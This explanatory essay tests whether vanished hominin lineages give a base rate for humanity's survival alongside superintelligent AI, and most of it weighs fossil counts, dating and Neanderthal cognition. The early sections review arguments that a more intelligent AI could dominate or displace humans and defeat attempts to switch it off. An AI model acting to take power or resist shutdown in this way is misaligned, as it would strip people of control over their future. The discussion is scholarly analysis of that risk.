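# Does the extinction of every other hominin lineage give a base rate for the coexistence of general intelligences?

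## What is claimed when vanished human species are cited about AI?

When anatomically modern humans first appeared around 300,000 years ago, about half a dozen closely related populations also lived in Africa, Europe, Asia and the Arabian Peninsula, according to the John Templeton Foundation, a philanthropy that funds research. They included Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small-bodied *Homo naledi* of southern Africa. Only *Homo sapiens* is alive today. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take this history as a warning. They argue that because only one of several highly intelligent kinds of human survived, people should not expect to coexist for long with any machines they build that are at least as intelligent as themselves.

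A *hominin* is any species, living or extinct, on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line. "Human" is a looser word, which many anthropologists use for Neanderthals and other extinct hominins as well as for *Homo sapiens*, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. Specialists disagree about which of these populations count as species, but the inference about AI does not depend on the answer, so the neutral word *lineage* is more useful. It means a population with its own long-separate ancestry, whether or not it is ranked as a species. A lineage *disappears* when it ends as a distinct population by any route, including slaughter, slow decline or interbreeding with a larger neighbour.

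A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. It serves as a first estimate for a new case. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, someone who knows nothing else about the next one would put its chance of doing the same at about 30 percent, then adjust that figure after learning about the cook or the rent. The estimate also depends on the reference class, because the new restaurant belongs both to the town and to its street, where restaurants may have closed much more often. In the hominin inference, each extinct lineage is a case, disappearance is the outcome, and humanity's future alongside advanced AI is the new case. On the crudest count, the rate is 100 percent, because every lineage except our own is extinct.

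### Uses of the hominin comparison

In his 2015 TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited the Neanderthals in reply to people who think they could simply shut down a computer that misbehaved. "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" he asked, according to Amara's transcript, adding that they certainly had reasons. He argued that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this than humans are. He used the Neanderthals, like the chimpanzees, to illustrate this one mechanism and did not count extinct species. He concluded only that people should not be confident of having the matter under control.

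A much fuller version appeared in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that gave some users menacing replies. In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, the essayist Erik Hoel, who trained as a neuroscientist, counts nine human species alive 300,000 years ago and writes, "All dead, except us." He says the cause was "almost certainly" killing, after some interbreeding, and dismisses specialists' doubts as "academic quibbling". A few lines later, he allows that there may have been no war and that *Homo sapiens* may just have hunted better and filled the same niche. Throughout, he maintains that a small difference between the parties was enough to decide the outcome. He adds that those rivals shared over 99 percent of our DNA, while AI systems share none, and he compares the companies building them to a tribe of Neanderthals who invite *Homo sapiens* to their fire in the hope of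 better hunting.

Hoel wrote that our ancestors were "maybe" slightly smarter, or maybe had cultural practices that helped them in war. Richard Coyne, who blogs about technology and culture, presents the guess about intelligence as the explanation in his summary. He writes that *Homo sapiens* has superior cunning, strips the other human species of their resources and outmanoeuvres them in battle.

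A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is often discussed, comes closest to stating a rate. Replying to a post by kpurens on the lessons of past extinctions, the commenter counts "maybe a dozen or so" upright, highly social species over several million years and calls our own "the last bipedal hominid standing". ("Hominid" is an older word for hominin; biologists now generally use it for a wider group that includes the great apes.) The commenter says "we" out-competed and extinguished all the others, acknowledges that some Neanderthal genes survive in living people, and concludes that "odds are" humans will share the fate of *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* if advanced AI competes with us ecologically.

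This reference class is far wider than Hoel's, which includes only the lineages alive when our species appeared. *Ardipithecus* lived more than four million years ago, so no *Homo sapiens* ever met one, and "we" has to mean the whole line of ancestors leading to living people. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they count different sets of lineages, so a fact that weakens one may not affect the other. Replying to the comment, kpurens said the fragmented anthropological record was one reason for leaving it out of the post.

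### The second species argument

The comparison with extinct humans is a special case of what writers on AI call the second species argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presents it in four steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities; another "species" with abilities superior to ours would come to dominate us in the same way; AI will in effect be such a species; therefore AI will dominate humans. AI Impacts' wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) collects earlier statements of the argument. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in 2019 of the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warned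 in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to the premise that artificial general intelligence would resemble a second, more powerful advanced species and the conclusion that this is scary, while conceding that the logic is "very far from airtight".

Discussions of AI and vanished human species often quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in his post *The Merge* that if two species both want to be the dominant one and only one can be, "they are going to have conflict". AI Impacts dates the remark to 2015, which is almost certainly too early, because the post describes what Altman has learned from working on OpenAI, and he and his co-founders announced that organisation only in December 2015. The post doesn't mention Neanderthals or any other extinct hominin. Altman argues that conflict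 follows when two parties want something they cannot share, and he offers no past cases. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* identifies the two species as humans and artificial superintelligence, which fits the passage, although Altman's opening lines also mention a genetically enhanced species as a possible successor. His preferred solution is for humans and machines to merge.

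Prominent warnings from 2025 and 2026 also draw on other comparisons. The abstract of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) likens a conflict between humans and superintelligent machines to a chess game against a modern program, in which even the best human players don't come close to winning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a television interviewer in 2023 that AI would make humans the second most intelligent beings on the planet (Fortune, 2023). At a conference in New York in May 2026, he spoke of a time "when we're not the only beings around". *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the evolutionary part of that talk was about competition between bands of chimpanzees. Hinton said this competition bred loyalty to one's own group and nastiness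 to others, and he expected the race between AI companies to produce beings that are "not nice" towards us in a similar way. Lichtenberg does not mention extinct human species.

Hinton does argue by counting, but he counts a different class of cases. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* recounts that on the podcast Big Technology he asked how many examples there are of a much smarter thing being controlled by a much less smart one, and the host answered "Zero". Zhao (2025), who interviewed him for a conference that December, reports that he named exactly one, a baby that controls its mother. Hinton is counting cases of control, not survival, and a lineage can lose control of its affairs without disappearing. In so small a class, a single case can matter a great deal, because it shows that the less intelligent party is sometimes in control and makes it possible to study how that happens. Hinton has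 based a proposal on this exception, that developers should design AI systems to care for people as a mother cares for her infant.

The hominin version involves a smaller gap between the parties than the general second species argument does. Gorillas are so far from humans in tool use, language and planning that their fate beside us may have little bearing on what happens between near equals. The Neanderthals are usually described as nearly as intelligent as the people who outlasted them, and Hoel's point about a small difference depends on this. There are also several extinct lineages to count, whereas every example in the gorilla problem involves the same dominant species. The outcome is harsher too. Gorillas and chimpanzees still exist, in forests whose future humans largely decide, and Grace and Young accordingly conclude that AI would dominate humans, while someone who reasons from the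 Neanderthals is talking about extinction.

Some objections to the general argument are weaker when the comparison is limited to hominins. Grace and Young note the objection that intelligence does not go with dominance across animals in general, since elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. But elephants and beetles want mostly different things, while two lineages of large-bodied, tool-using hunters in one valley would have wanted the same things. Another objection applies fully to hominins: human dominance may come from communication and from knowledge stored in culture and artefacts, rather than from individuals' cognitive abilities. If a richer culture or a larger network of neighbours decided the contest between *Homo sapiens* and the others, the outcome is poor evidence about the effects of a difference in intelligence. Grace and Young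 also note that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries have regained independence. These encounters were between groups with equal native ability and very unequal power, and people who draw lessons from the Neanderthals rarely include them in the reference class.

### How strong a claim?

Three different claims can stand behind a mention of the Neanderthals, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

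The possibility claim is that when two lineages of similar intelligence exist at the same time, one can disappear because of the other. A single well-established case proves this, even if other lineages coexisted peacefully for a long time. Bostrom needs only this claim because he is addressing people who feel sure they will stay in control. One example of a party that had every reason to stop a cleverer rival and failed is enough to unsettle them.

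The base-rate claim is that one of the two lineages disappears in most cases. Anyone who accepts it has reason to think humans are more likely than not to disappear once comparable AI exists, unless something particular to AI changes the estimate. A single case is weak evidence for this claim, which depends on the full count of cases, including any pairs of lineages that both survived. The phrase "Odds are", in the reply to kpurens, expresses a claim of this kind.

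The universal claim is that one of the two always disappears when they want the same things. Even if every known case fits, the claim isn't established without an explanation of why no exception could occur, and a single lasting coexistence would refute it. Altman also makes a universal claim, but only about conflict. He does not say that the loser of every such conflict dies out.

Hoel moves between the three claims. He is claiming a possibility when he writes that creating competitors to one's own species carries "huge unknown risks", and few people would dispute it. But when he asks readers what they think happens "in the long run" between humans and entities with no shared DNA, he expects them to answer with a rule. A reader who accepts the possibility may end up believing the rule without having seen any further evidence.

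### The premises of the base-rate claim

Of the three claims, the base-rate claim depends most on the hominin record as evidence. Many people would grant the possibility without any fossils, and a handful of lineages could hardly establish a universal law. The argument for the base-rate claim goes as follows.

1. The other hominin lineages had general intelligence close enough to that of *Homo sapiens* for their histories to be comparable cases.
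2. The lineages did not last together. Where two of them existed at the same time, the overlap was short, and at most one came out of it.
3. The rival lineage caused the disappearance, by killing, by competition for food and land, or through some other effect of its presence.
4. The cases are numerous enough, and independent enough of one another, to support a rate.
5. The sample is unbiased, so that a pair of lineages that both lasted would have been as likely to enter the count as a pair that did not.
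6. AI belongs in the class, with humans in the place of the lineages that disappeared, and nothing known beforehand marks its arrival as a different kind of event.

From these it follows that, in the absence of other information, humans will probably disappear after AI of comparable or greater intelligence arrives.

None of the writers quoted above defends all six premises. Hoel and the commenter on the Forum rely almost entirely on the one about cause. Hoel's uncertainty about war doesn't weaken his argument, since a lineage that starved after newcomers took its hunting grounds still disappeared because of a rival. The argument is weaker if the rival was incidental, because the rate would then measure how often hominin lineages die out for any reason. Nearly all species that have ever lived are extinct, so a high rate would not be evidence about rivals. If the last premise is false, the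 rate could be accurate for hominins and still have no bearing on machines.

A base rate depends on what counts as a case. On Hoel's count of nine species, eight vanished, which gives eight cases if each extinct lineage is one. But coexistence is a relation between two parties, and nine lineages make 36 possible pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). Only eight of those pairs include *Homo sapiens*. In the other 28, both parties are extinct, so neither can be the survivor of a contest with the other, and many of these pairs lived too far apart ever to have met. Someone could also argue that the spread of one species across the world was a single event with eight consequences, and so a single case. The facts are the same under all three counts, but the evidence for a rate ranges from fair to almost nothing.

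The tally also doesn't show which party would disappear. A finding that two comparably intelligent lineages seldom last together would imply that either humans or AI will disappear, but by itself it gives no reason to expect AI to be the survivor. The claim in premise 6 that humans would lose rests on the second species argument, in which the more intelligent party prevails. Applying that argument to the hominins requires *Homo sapiens* to have been the more intelligent party. That is a claim about the minds of people known mostly from bones and stone tools, and Hoel himself qualified it with a "maybe".

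## Which other hominin lineages were there, and how intelligent were they?

Hoel's nine human species match a list in palaeontologist Nick Longrich's 2019 article for The Conversation, *Were other humans the first victims of the sixth mass extinction?* Besides *Homo sapiens*, Longrich names the Neanderthals of Europe, the Denisovans of Asia, *Homo erectus* in Indonesia, *Homo rhodesiensis* in central Africa, *Homo naledi* in South Africa, *Homo luzonensis* in the Philippines, *Homo floresiensis* (the "hobbits") in Indonesia, and the Red Deer Cave people of China. He writes that all eight had disappeared by 10,000 years ago.

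Other popular accounts give different totals. Newton's *It turns out we aren't as unique as we think we are* describes five species that lived alongside ours, and Larmer's *Inside the hunt for the other humans* (2025) reports at least six. Discover's *Just How Many Extinct Types of Human Did Our Ancestors Meet?* counts "seven or more" types of human, including "ghost populations", which geneticists infer from DNA without any fossils.

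### Why the count is unstable

New finds have increased the number of known hominin lineages. According to Discover, *Homo naledi*, *Homo luzonensis* and the Denisovans all became known within one decade, and the first Denisovan find was a finger bone that nobody could have recognised as a new branch of humanity without its DNA.

DNA evidence has also removed a lineage from the list. Longrich could treat the Red Deer Cave people of southwestern China as a separate lineage because their bones look archaic in some respects. In 2022, however, geneticists published a genome from one of the skulls, about 14,000 years old, and placed it within *Homo sapiens*. That leaves seven lineages on Longrich's list besides our own. It also removes the main reason for saying that another lineage survived until close to 10,000 years ago, since none of the seven has left a secure trace from the past 30,000 years.

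In 2021 researchers based a new species, *Homo longi*, on the Harbin skull, a large and nearly complete cranium from northeastern China. Larmer's six include that species. In 2025 researchers recovered Denisovan-type mitochondrial DNA from the plaque on the skull's tooth and matching proteins from the bone, so anyone who lists both *Homo longi* and the Denisovans is probably counting one lineage twice.

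Part of the disagreement is about how to classify fossils, not about new evidence. Anthropologists call colleagues who group varied fossils into a few broad species "lumpers", and those who name each distinctive group separately "splitters". The two camps have disagreed about Neanderthals since 1864, when William King named *Homo neanderthalensis* from a single partial skeleton. The archaeologist Nowell describes the alternative name, *Homo sapiens neanderthalensis*, which makes them a subspecies of our own species. The palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer notes in Rozenberg Quarterly's *We are living through a paradigm shift in our understanding* that there are many definitions of a species. Classifying both Neanderthals and Denisovans as *Homo sapiens* would remove the two most intelligent entries from the list of other species and leave the small-brained ones. Counting lineages instead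 of species keeps both on the list.

*Homo heidelbergensis* is the hardest entry to count. Some specialists use the name for large-brained people who lived in both Europe and Africa before and around 300,000 years ago, while others call the African ones *Homo rhodesiensis*. Many regard one or other of these populations as ancestral to Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* or both. If a population gradually changes into its descendants, its lineage has not gone extinct. *Homo heidelbergensis* therefore counts as a case only if some branch of it lived on beside its descendants and then died out.

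Popular lists may also leave out some lineages. Burhan, Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue*, suggest that modern humans may have replaced an older population on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. In the cave they excavated, simple cobble tools gave way by about 40,000 years ago to a very different culture with art and ornaments. Nobody has found a bone of the earlier inhabitants, who could have been *Homo erectus*, a dwarfed descendant of it, or Denisovans. On Borneo, Curnoe, Sauffi and colleagues (2025), in *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)*, describe an unusually massive front tooth from sediment 52,000 to 55,000 years old. Its shape points to an archaic human, but they do not assign it to a species.

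### The lineages and their last known dates

The table lists the seven lineages left after excluding the Red Deer Cave people. The dates for Neanderthals and Denisovans come from a Gresham College lecture (2024), those for the three Southeast Asian lineages from the survey in Curnoe and colleagues' paper, and those for *Homo naledi* from *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026). The table treats contact with *Homo sapiens* as shown only where there is direct evidence of it.

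| Lineage | Region | Latest secure date (years ago) | Brain size | Contact with *H. sapiens* | Source of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia, east to Siberia | 38,000 | Slightly larger than ours on average | Shown | Gresham College |
| Denisovans | Siberia and East Asia, probably Southeast Asia | About 50,000, perhaps later | About 1,420 ml (Harbin skull) | Shown | Gresham College |
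| Late *H. erectus* | Java | 117,000–108,000 | About 800–1,100 ml in Indonesian skulls | Unknown | Curnoe and colleagues |
| *H. floresiensis* | Flores | 100,000–60,000 | Below 465 ml | Unknown | Curnoe and colleagues |
| *H. luzonensis* | Luzon | About 67,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Curnoe and colleagues |
| *H. naledi* | Southern Africa | 335,000–241,000 | 465–610 ml | Unknown | Cofran and colleagues |
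| *H. heidelbergensis* or *rhodesiensis* | Europe and Africa | None agreed; the Kabwe skull from Zambia is about 300,000 years old | 1,165 ml (Ceprano skull, Italy) | Unknown | None |

Living people carry DNA from Neanderthals and Denisovans, so *Homo sapiens* certainly met both. There is no comparable evidence of contact with the other five. Curnoe and colleagues note that the oldest claimed *Homo sapiens* sites in Southeast Asia and Australia, dated to roughly 63,000 to 77,000 years ago, overlap in age with the deposits that held *Homo floresiensis* or *Homo luzonensis*. But they report no archaeological sign that *Homo sapiens* met either species and no trace of interbreeding in living people. Several of the early dates are also disputed. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils on Java are about 30,000 years older than the earliest of those sites.

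These dates are for the last known fossil of each lineage, which almost always predates the extinction, because very few bodies fossilise and excavators find only a small fraction of those that do. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect, after the two researchers who described it in 1982.

The fewer fossils we have of a lineage, the longer it may have survived after the last one. If fossils are equally likely to come from any moment of a lineage's existence, the expected gap between the last find and the true end equals the average gap between neighbouring finds. Five finds spread over 100,000 years are 25,000 years apart on average, so the best guess is that the lineage survived about 25,000 years after the last one. A range with a 95 percent chance of including the true end is much wider. For *n* finds covering a span *R*, it extends past the last find by *R* × (0.05^(−1/(*n*−1))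 − 1), which is about 111,000 years for these five finds and 17,000 years for twenty finds over the same span. Real finds also cluster in a few well-explored caves, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

A lineage may have survived long after its most recent known fossils. Every published *Homo naledi* skeleton comes from one cave system near Johannesburg, and the bones in one part of it entered between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. The lineage could have ended soon afterwards or 150,000 years later. New finds can also change a lineage's last known date considerably. If the Borneo tooth turned out to be from *Homo erectus*, the species would have survived in the region for at least 50,000 years longer than the Javanese fossils show. Researchers have already identified a Denisovan rib from the Tibetan plateau in a layer between 48,000 and 32,000 years old.

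Dating mistakes can also make a lineage seem to have survived longer than it did. The discoverers of *Homo floresiensis* first dated its bones to about 18,000 years ago, but later work on the cave's layers showed that they were at least 60,000 years old. Incomplete sampling, however, makes any overlap between lineages look shorter than it was, because the first *Homo sapiens* fossil in a region is younger than the first arrival. This bias affects any claim that the lineages coexisted only briefly.

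### How intelligent were the Neanderthals?

For a century and a half Neanderthals were the standard example of the dull-witted caveman, but their reputation has since risen steeply. ScienceAlert's *Brain scans reveal a surprise about Neanderthal intelligence* lists signs that they used tools to make fire, made glue and antibacterial medicines, tailored clothes, dived for shells and created abstract art, in many cases well before modern humans did. Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* adds a "fat factory" where they processed fat on a large scale. Archaeologists have excavated skeletons from apparent graves at La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France and Shanidar in Iraq, but still disagree about which were deliberate burials.

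The structures in Bruniquel Cave in southwestern France are harder to dismiss. About 176,000 years ago, somebody broke off some 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres from the entrance, where no daylight reaches. Neanderthals were the only people known to be in western Europe at the time. The builders needed lamps or torches and probably some division of labour, though their purpose is still unknown.

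A fair comparison is between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* of the same period. The review article *Neandertals revised* points out that the great changes in the archaeological record, including representational images and the settlement of the Arctic and Australia, came only around 40,000 years ago. That was tens of thousands of years after modern humans first left Africa. Before these changes, according to the article, Neanderthals did not stand out as behaviourally simpler than their near-modern contemporaries in Africa.

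The archaeological comparison also has a built-in bias. Few artefacts are found beside a skeleton that identifies their maker, so archaeologists often infer who made an object from its sophistication. Burhan and colleagues attribute a Sulawesi cave painting at least 51,200 years old to *Homo sapiens* partly because no other species is known to have made figurative art. That may well be correct. But if archaeologists attribute every painting whose maker is unknown to our own species for that reason, the absence of paintings attributed to other species is partly a result of the rule, and isn't independent evidence that they lacked the ability.

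According to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, Neanderthals had longer, lower skulls than ours, and many experts inferred from this that they spoke poorly, planned badly and had limited short-term memory. In 2018 a team including Naomichi Ogihara tried to measure the brain regions that fossil skulls had once held. They used brain scans of living people to build an average brain inside an average skull. They then deformed that skull on a computer until its inner surface matched a fossil's, applied the same deformation to the brain, and measured the volume of each region. Goldfield's *The Neanderthal Brain* reports that, in a comparison of four Neanderthal and four early *Homo sapiens* skulls, the reconstructed *Homo sapiens* brains had a larger cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contributes to movement, language and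 memory.

Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, compared those differences with variation among people alive today. They applied the same kind of mapping to scans of two groups, one in China and one in the United States, and compared the groups' average volumes for 13 brain regions. In nine regions, the living groups differed from each other by more than Neanderthals had differed from the *Homo sapiens* of their time. When the brain was divided into 116 areas, 43 percent differed significantly between the two living groups, according to Infobae's *¿Los neandertales eran igual de ingeniosos que los humanos modernos?* (2026). News reports differ on the number of people scanned. Live Science gives 100 in each group, while GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* gives 200 for the people of European descent.

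The researchers also estimated that the Neanderthal differences would produce a gap in mental ability of no more than 0.14 standard deviations. This kind of estimate multiplies the difference in a region's size by the correlation between that region's size and test performance in living people. These correlations are weak. If a region differed in size by a full standard deviation but had a correlation of only 0.1 with performance, the predicted gap would be 0.1 standard deviations. If scores in both populations followed the usual bell curve, a gap of 0.14 would mean that a random member of the higher-scoring population outscored a random member of the other about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap.

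Ogihara accepts that interbreeding with a larger population contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, but he thinks a full explanation must include some difference in intelligence, however small. He argues in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that a slight average difference in thinking or behaviour could affect evolution if it lasted for enough generations. Live Science reports that Schoenemann and colleagues accept that small differences can matter in this way, and one of the larger differences they examined is in an area linked to attention and self-control. But they argue that Neanderthals vanished too soon after modern humans arrived for such slight differences to have clearly contributed.

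*The false dichotomy* (2016) raises an older objection. It argues that scholars who call Neanderthals indistinguishable from *Homo sapiens* have to ignore the differences between their skulls. It also argues that two kinds of human could think differently, in ways natural selection could act on, without one being inferior to the other.

The brain study is weaker evidence on this question than its headlines suggest. If the volume of a brain region barely predicts how well its owner thinks, then similarities and differences in volume are both weak evidence of how alike two minds were. Two brains of the same shape could also differ in wiring or chemistry in ways that leave no mark on bone, and the Neanderthal data still come from a few reconstructed skulls. The study removes one reason to think Neanderthals were less intelligent than us, but the case that they were about as intelligent depends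 more on Bruniquel, the glue and the medicines.

Near-equality in intelligence makes the Neanderthals a better comparison for the AI argument's base-rate claim, whose first premise requires the extinct lineages to be comparably intelligent, but a worse example for its other half, in which a cleverer party displaces a less clever one. Hoel needs the gap to have been small but decisive. Ogihara supports him on this, but Schoenemann does not.

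### Denisovans and the smaller-brained lineages

The evidence for Denisovan intelligence is much thinner. Denisova Cave in Siberia has yielded about ten Denisovan fossils, mostly teeth and fragments, along with DNA from its sediments. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* (Jacobs, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) describes stone tools, pendants and a mammoth-ivory figurine from the cave. But Neanderthals and modern humans also used the cave, and the ornaments come from the later layers, when modern humans could have made them. The Harbin skull shows that at least one Denisovan had a brain as large as ours. One bone fragment from the cave belonged to a child of a Neanderthal and a Denisovan, which also suggests that the two groups were not very different. Most of the argument for Denisovan intelligence therefore depends on the evidence for Neanderthal intelligence.

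*Homo floresiensis* had a brain about a third the size of ours. Its ancestors crossed deep water to reach Flores, but Burhan and colleagues think such crossings were probably accidental, which would make them poor evidence of planning. Longrich describes *Homo luzonensis* as small-brained too, though nobody has found any part of its braincase. The species is known from teeth, a few hand and foot bones and a piece of thighbone.

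Researchers dispute how intelligent *Homo naledi* was. Its brain size was in the range of *Australopithecus*, the more ape-like hominins that lived in Africa over a million years earlier. Yet its discoverers argue that it carried its dead into chambers 30 metres underground and more than 80 metres from today's entrances, possibly by firelight, and buried some of them in pits. These would be the oldest known burials, but several specialists have rejected the evidence. Cofran and colleagues, one of whom is among the discoverers, defend the claim that *Homo naledi* deliberately disposed of bodies. They also report that part of its frontal lobe, in an area that living people use for speech and toolmaking, has a human-like form. But they caution that the shape of the forehead region could be a by-product of how the brain sat above the eye sockets, that no clear stone-tool culture has turned up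 in the cave, and that many animals treat their dead in special ways.

Cofran and colleagues also warn that brain size, whether absolute or relative to the body, is a limited guide to how an extinct hominin thought and behaved. If the claims that *Homo naledi* buried its dead hold up, brain size is a poor way to decide which lineages belong in the comparison, and even *Homo floresiensis* might need to be reconsidered. For now, *Homo naledi* adds little to the count either way, because there is no evidence that the species ever met *Homo sapiens*.

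*Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis* fall in between. The Indonesian *Homo erectus* skulls in Cofran and colleagues' comparison held brains 30 to 80 percent larger than the largest known from *Homo naledi*, or roughly 800 to 1,100 ml. The average for living people is about 1,350 ml. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* reports 1,165 ml for the Ceprano skull from Italy, which is 400,000 years old and may represent the ancestral form of *Homo heidelbergensis*. People with such brains may have been capable of a good deal, but no *Homo erectus* site has produced anything like Bruniquel. *Homo heidelbergensis* may not have died out as a separate lineage.

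### The cases that remain

Longrich lists eight lineages, or seven without the Red Deer Cave people. On present evidence, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* don't meet the standard of comparable intelligence, and *Homo luzonensis* can't be counted because nothing is known about its brain. Of the remaining four, Neanderthals have a strong claim and Denisovans a reasonable one. A generous standard could add a third, either late *Homo erectus* or a late African branch of *Homo heidelbergensis*, if one existed. The unidentified people of Borneo and Sulawesi can't be added to the total until someone identifies them.

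The crude extinction rate stays at 100 percent as lineages are dropped from the comparison, because the dropped lineages are extinct too. But two out of two is much weaker evidence than eight out of eight that the next case will end the same way.

Neanderthals and Denisovans are also close relatives. Nuclear DNA shows that they are sister groups, whose common ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago and only later split into two lineages. Some specialists who compare skull shapes instead place the Harbin skull and its relatives nearer to *Homo sapiens*, but DNA is more direct evidence of ancestry. If both lineages died out because of a weakness inherited from those common ancestors, the tally would still include two separate disappearances.

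## How long did hominin lineages coexist?

The second premise of the base-rate claim is that any overlap between two hominin lineages was short. Whether this is true depends on whether we count *global coexistence*, in which two lineages were alive at the same time anywhere on Earth, or only *local coexistence*, in which they also lived in the same region and so could meet. *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals coexisted globally for about a quarter of a million years. In France and northern Spain, one of the most closely dated regions, they probably overlapped for only two or three thousand years.

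### Alive at the same time

The most useful dates for comparing lineages come from van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*. They collected 385 fossil occurrences, each a record of a species at a particular place and date, and estimated when 17 hominin species began and ended. For most of these species, they also list the published ages of the oldest and youngest fossils.

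These estimates allow for undiscovered fossils by using the spacing of the known ones to extend each species' existence at both ends. In the "time-based" model, the rate of fossilisation can change every million years. In the "within-lifetime" model, fossils are rarer near the beginning and end of a species' existence, when it had few members. Compared with the published dates, the first model lengthens the average species' existence by 0.52 million years and the second by 0.76 million. This brings hominins closer to the mammalian average of about a million years.

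The table gives the overlaps calculated from these dates. *Paranthropus boisei* was a heavy-jawed East African hominin outside the genus *Homo*, with a brain little more than a third the size of ours. *Homo habilis* was an early member of *Homo*. *Homo erectus* here includes both African and Asian forms.

| Pair | Overlap on published dates (years) | Time-based model (years) | Within-lifetime model (years) |
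|---|---|---|---|
| *P. boisei* and *H. erectus* | 510,000 | 800,000 | 1,650,000 |
| *H. habilis* and *H. erectus* | 160,000 | 880,000 | 1,300,000 |
| *H. erectus* and *H. sapiens* | 170,000 | 330,000 | 310,000 |
| Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* | 90,000 | 320,000 | 310,000 |

Published fossils of *P. boisei* date from 2.30 to 1.30 million years ago, and those of *H. erectus* begin 1.81 million years ago, so the two overlap by about half a million years. The time-based model moves the start of *H. erectus* back to 2.11 million years ago and hardly changes the end of *P. boisei*, which raises the overlap to 0.8 million years. The within-lifetime figure is twice as large because that model puts the end of *P. boisei* at 0.69 million years ago. But the 95 percent interval for that date runs from 1.13 to 0.31 million years ago, so the figure is very rough.

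The published dates understate how long Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped, and the models overstate it. The published dates start the Neanderthals only 130,000 years ago, but *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* points out that bones from Sima de los Huesos, a Spanish cave site between 430,000 and 300,000 years old, carry nuclear DNA from the Neanderthal line. Both models end the Neanderthals about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years later than archaeologists accept, and their 95 percent intervals exclude the accepted date. An error of 30,000 years is small for a species that lasted hundreds of thousands of years, but it is several times longer than most estimates of the overlap in Europe.

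If *Homo sapiens* appeared 300,000 years ago and the last Neanderthals died about 40,000 years ago, the two coexisted for about 260,000 years. The overlap is longer if we count lineages instead of named species. The *Hypothesis* paper dates the split between our line and the common line of Neanderthals and Denisovans to between 825,000 and 694,000 years ago, so both lines existed for at least 650,000 years.

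The published overlap between *H. erectus* and *H. sapiens* needs a similar correction. It is based on *H. erectus* surviving until 30,000 years ago, but the species' last known fossils on Java are more than 100,000 years old. Even with that earlier end date, the two species overlapped for nearly 200,000 years.

On present evidence, *Homo sapiens* has been the only hominin for roughly the last 40,000 of its 300,000 years, so "not for long" is false as a description of global coexistence. But the people who make the AI argument could reply that local coexistence is the closer comparison. *H. erectus* on Java and the first *H. sapiens* in Africa lived thousands of kilometres apart, and neither could have harmed the other, whereas humans and AI systems would not be separated in this way.

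### In the same place

Fossils are poor evidence that two lineages met. Bones in a single deposit may have accumulated over tens of thousands of years from an area of hundreds of square kilometres, so two species found together may never have met. Footprints in mud give a much more precise time and place.

About 1.5 million years ago, several hominins walked across wet silt at the edge of a lake in what is now northern Kenya. *Footprint evidence for locomotor diversity and shared habitats among early Pleistocene hominins* (Hatala, Roach and colleagues, 2024) describes a trail of 13 prints left by one individual and three isolated prints that probably came from three others. The silt has no drying cracks and few of the tracks overlap, so fresh sediment must have covered them within hours or a few days.

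When modern humans sink deeper into soft ground, their footprints become more arched, because the foot rolls from heel to sole to toe. Hatala and colleagues compared the Kenyan prints with 340 modern human ones. Two of the isolated prints were as arched as a modern human's would be at that depth, but the prints in the trail were much flatter. The angle of the walker's big toe also varied by 15.9 degrees between steps on the left foot and 19.1 degrees on the right, compared with an expected 1.4 to 10.6 degrees in modern human footprints.

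Hatala and colleagues attribute the trail to *P. boisei* and the isolated prints to *H. erectus*. They found the same two kinds of track together on a surface about 40 kilometres away. The Kenyan footprint sites fall within a period of about 200,000 years, which suggests that the two species visited the same lakeshores repeatedly. However, there is no skeleton to identify the walkers, and a single species with a far more variable gait than ours could have left all the prints. The team thinks two species more likely, partly because foot bones from the period also differ.

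They suggest that competition between the two hominins was low or neutral, since the teeth and jaws of the two seem adapted to different foods. The footprints don't show whether they competed. This is the best evidence that two hominins could share a landscape for a very long time, but it is weak evidence about coexistence between near equals, because *P. boisei* was too small-brained, and probably too different in diet, to be a good stand-in for either party in the AI argument.

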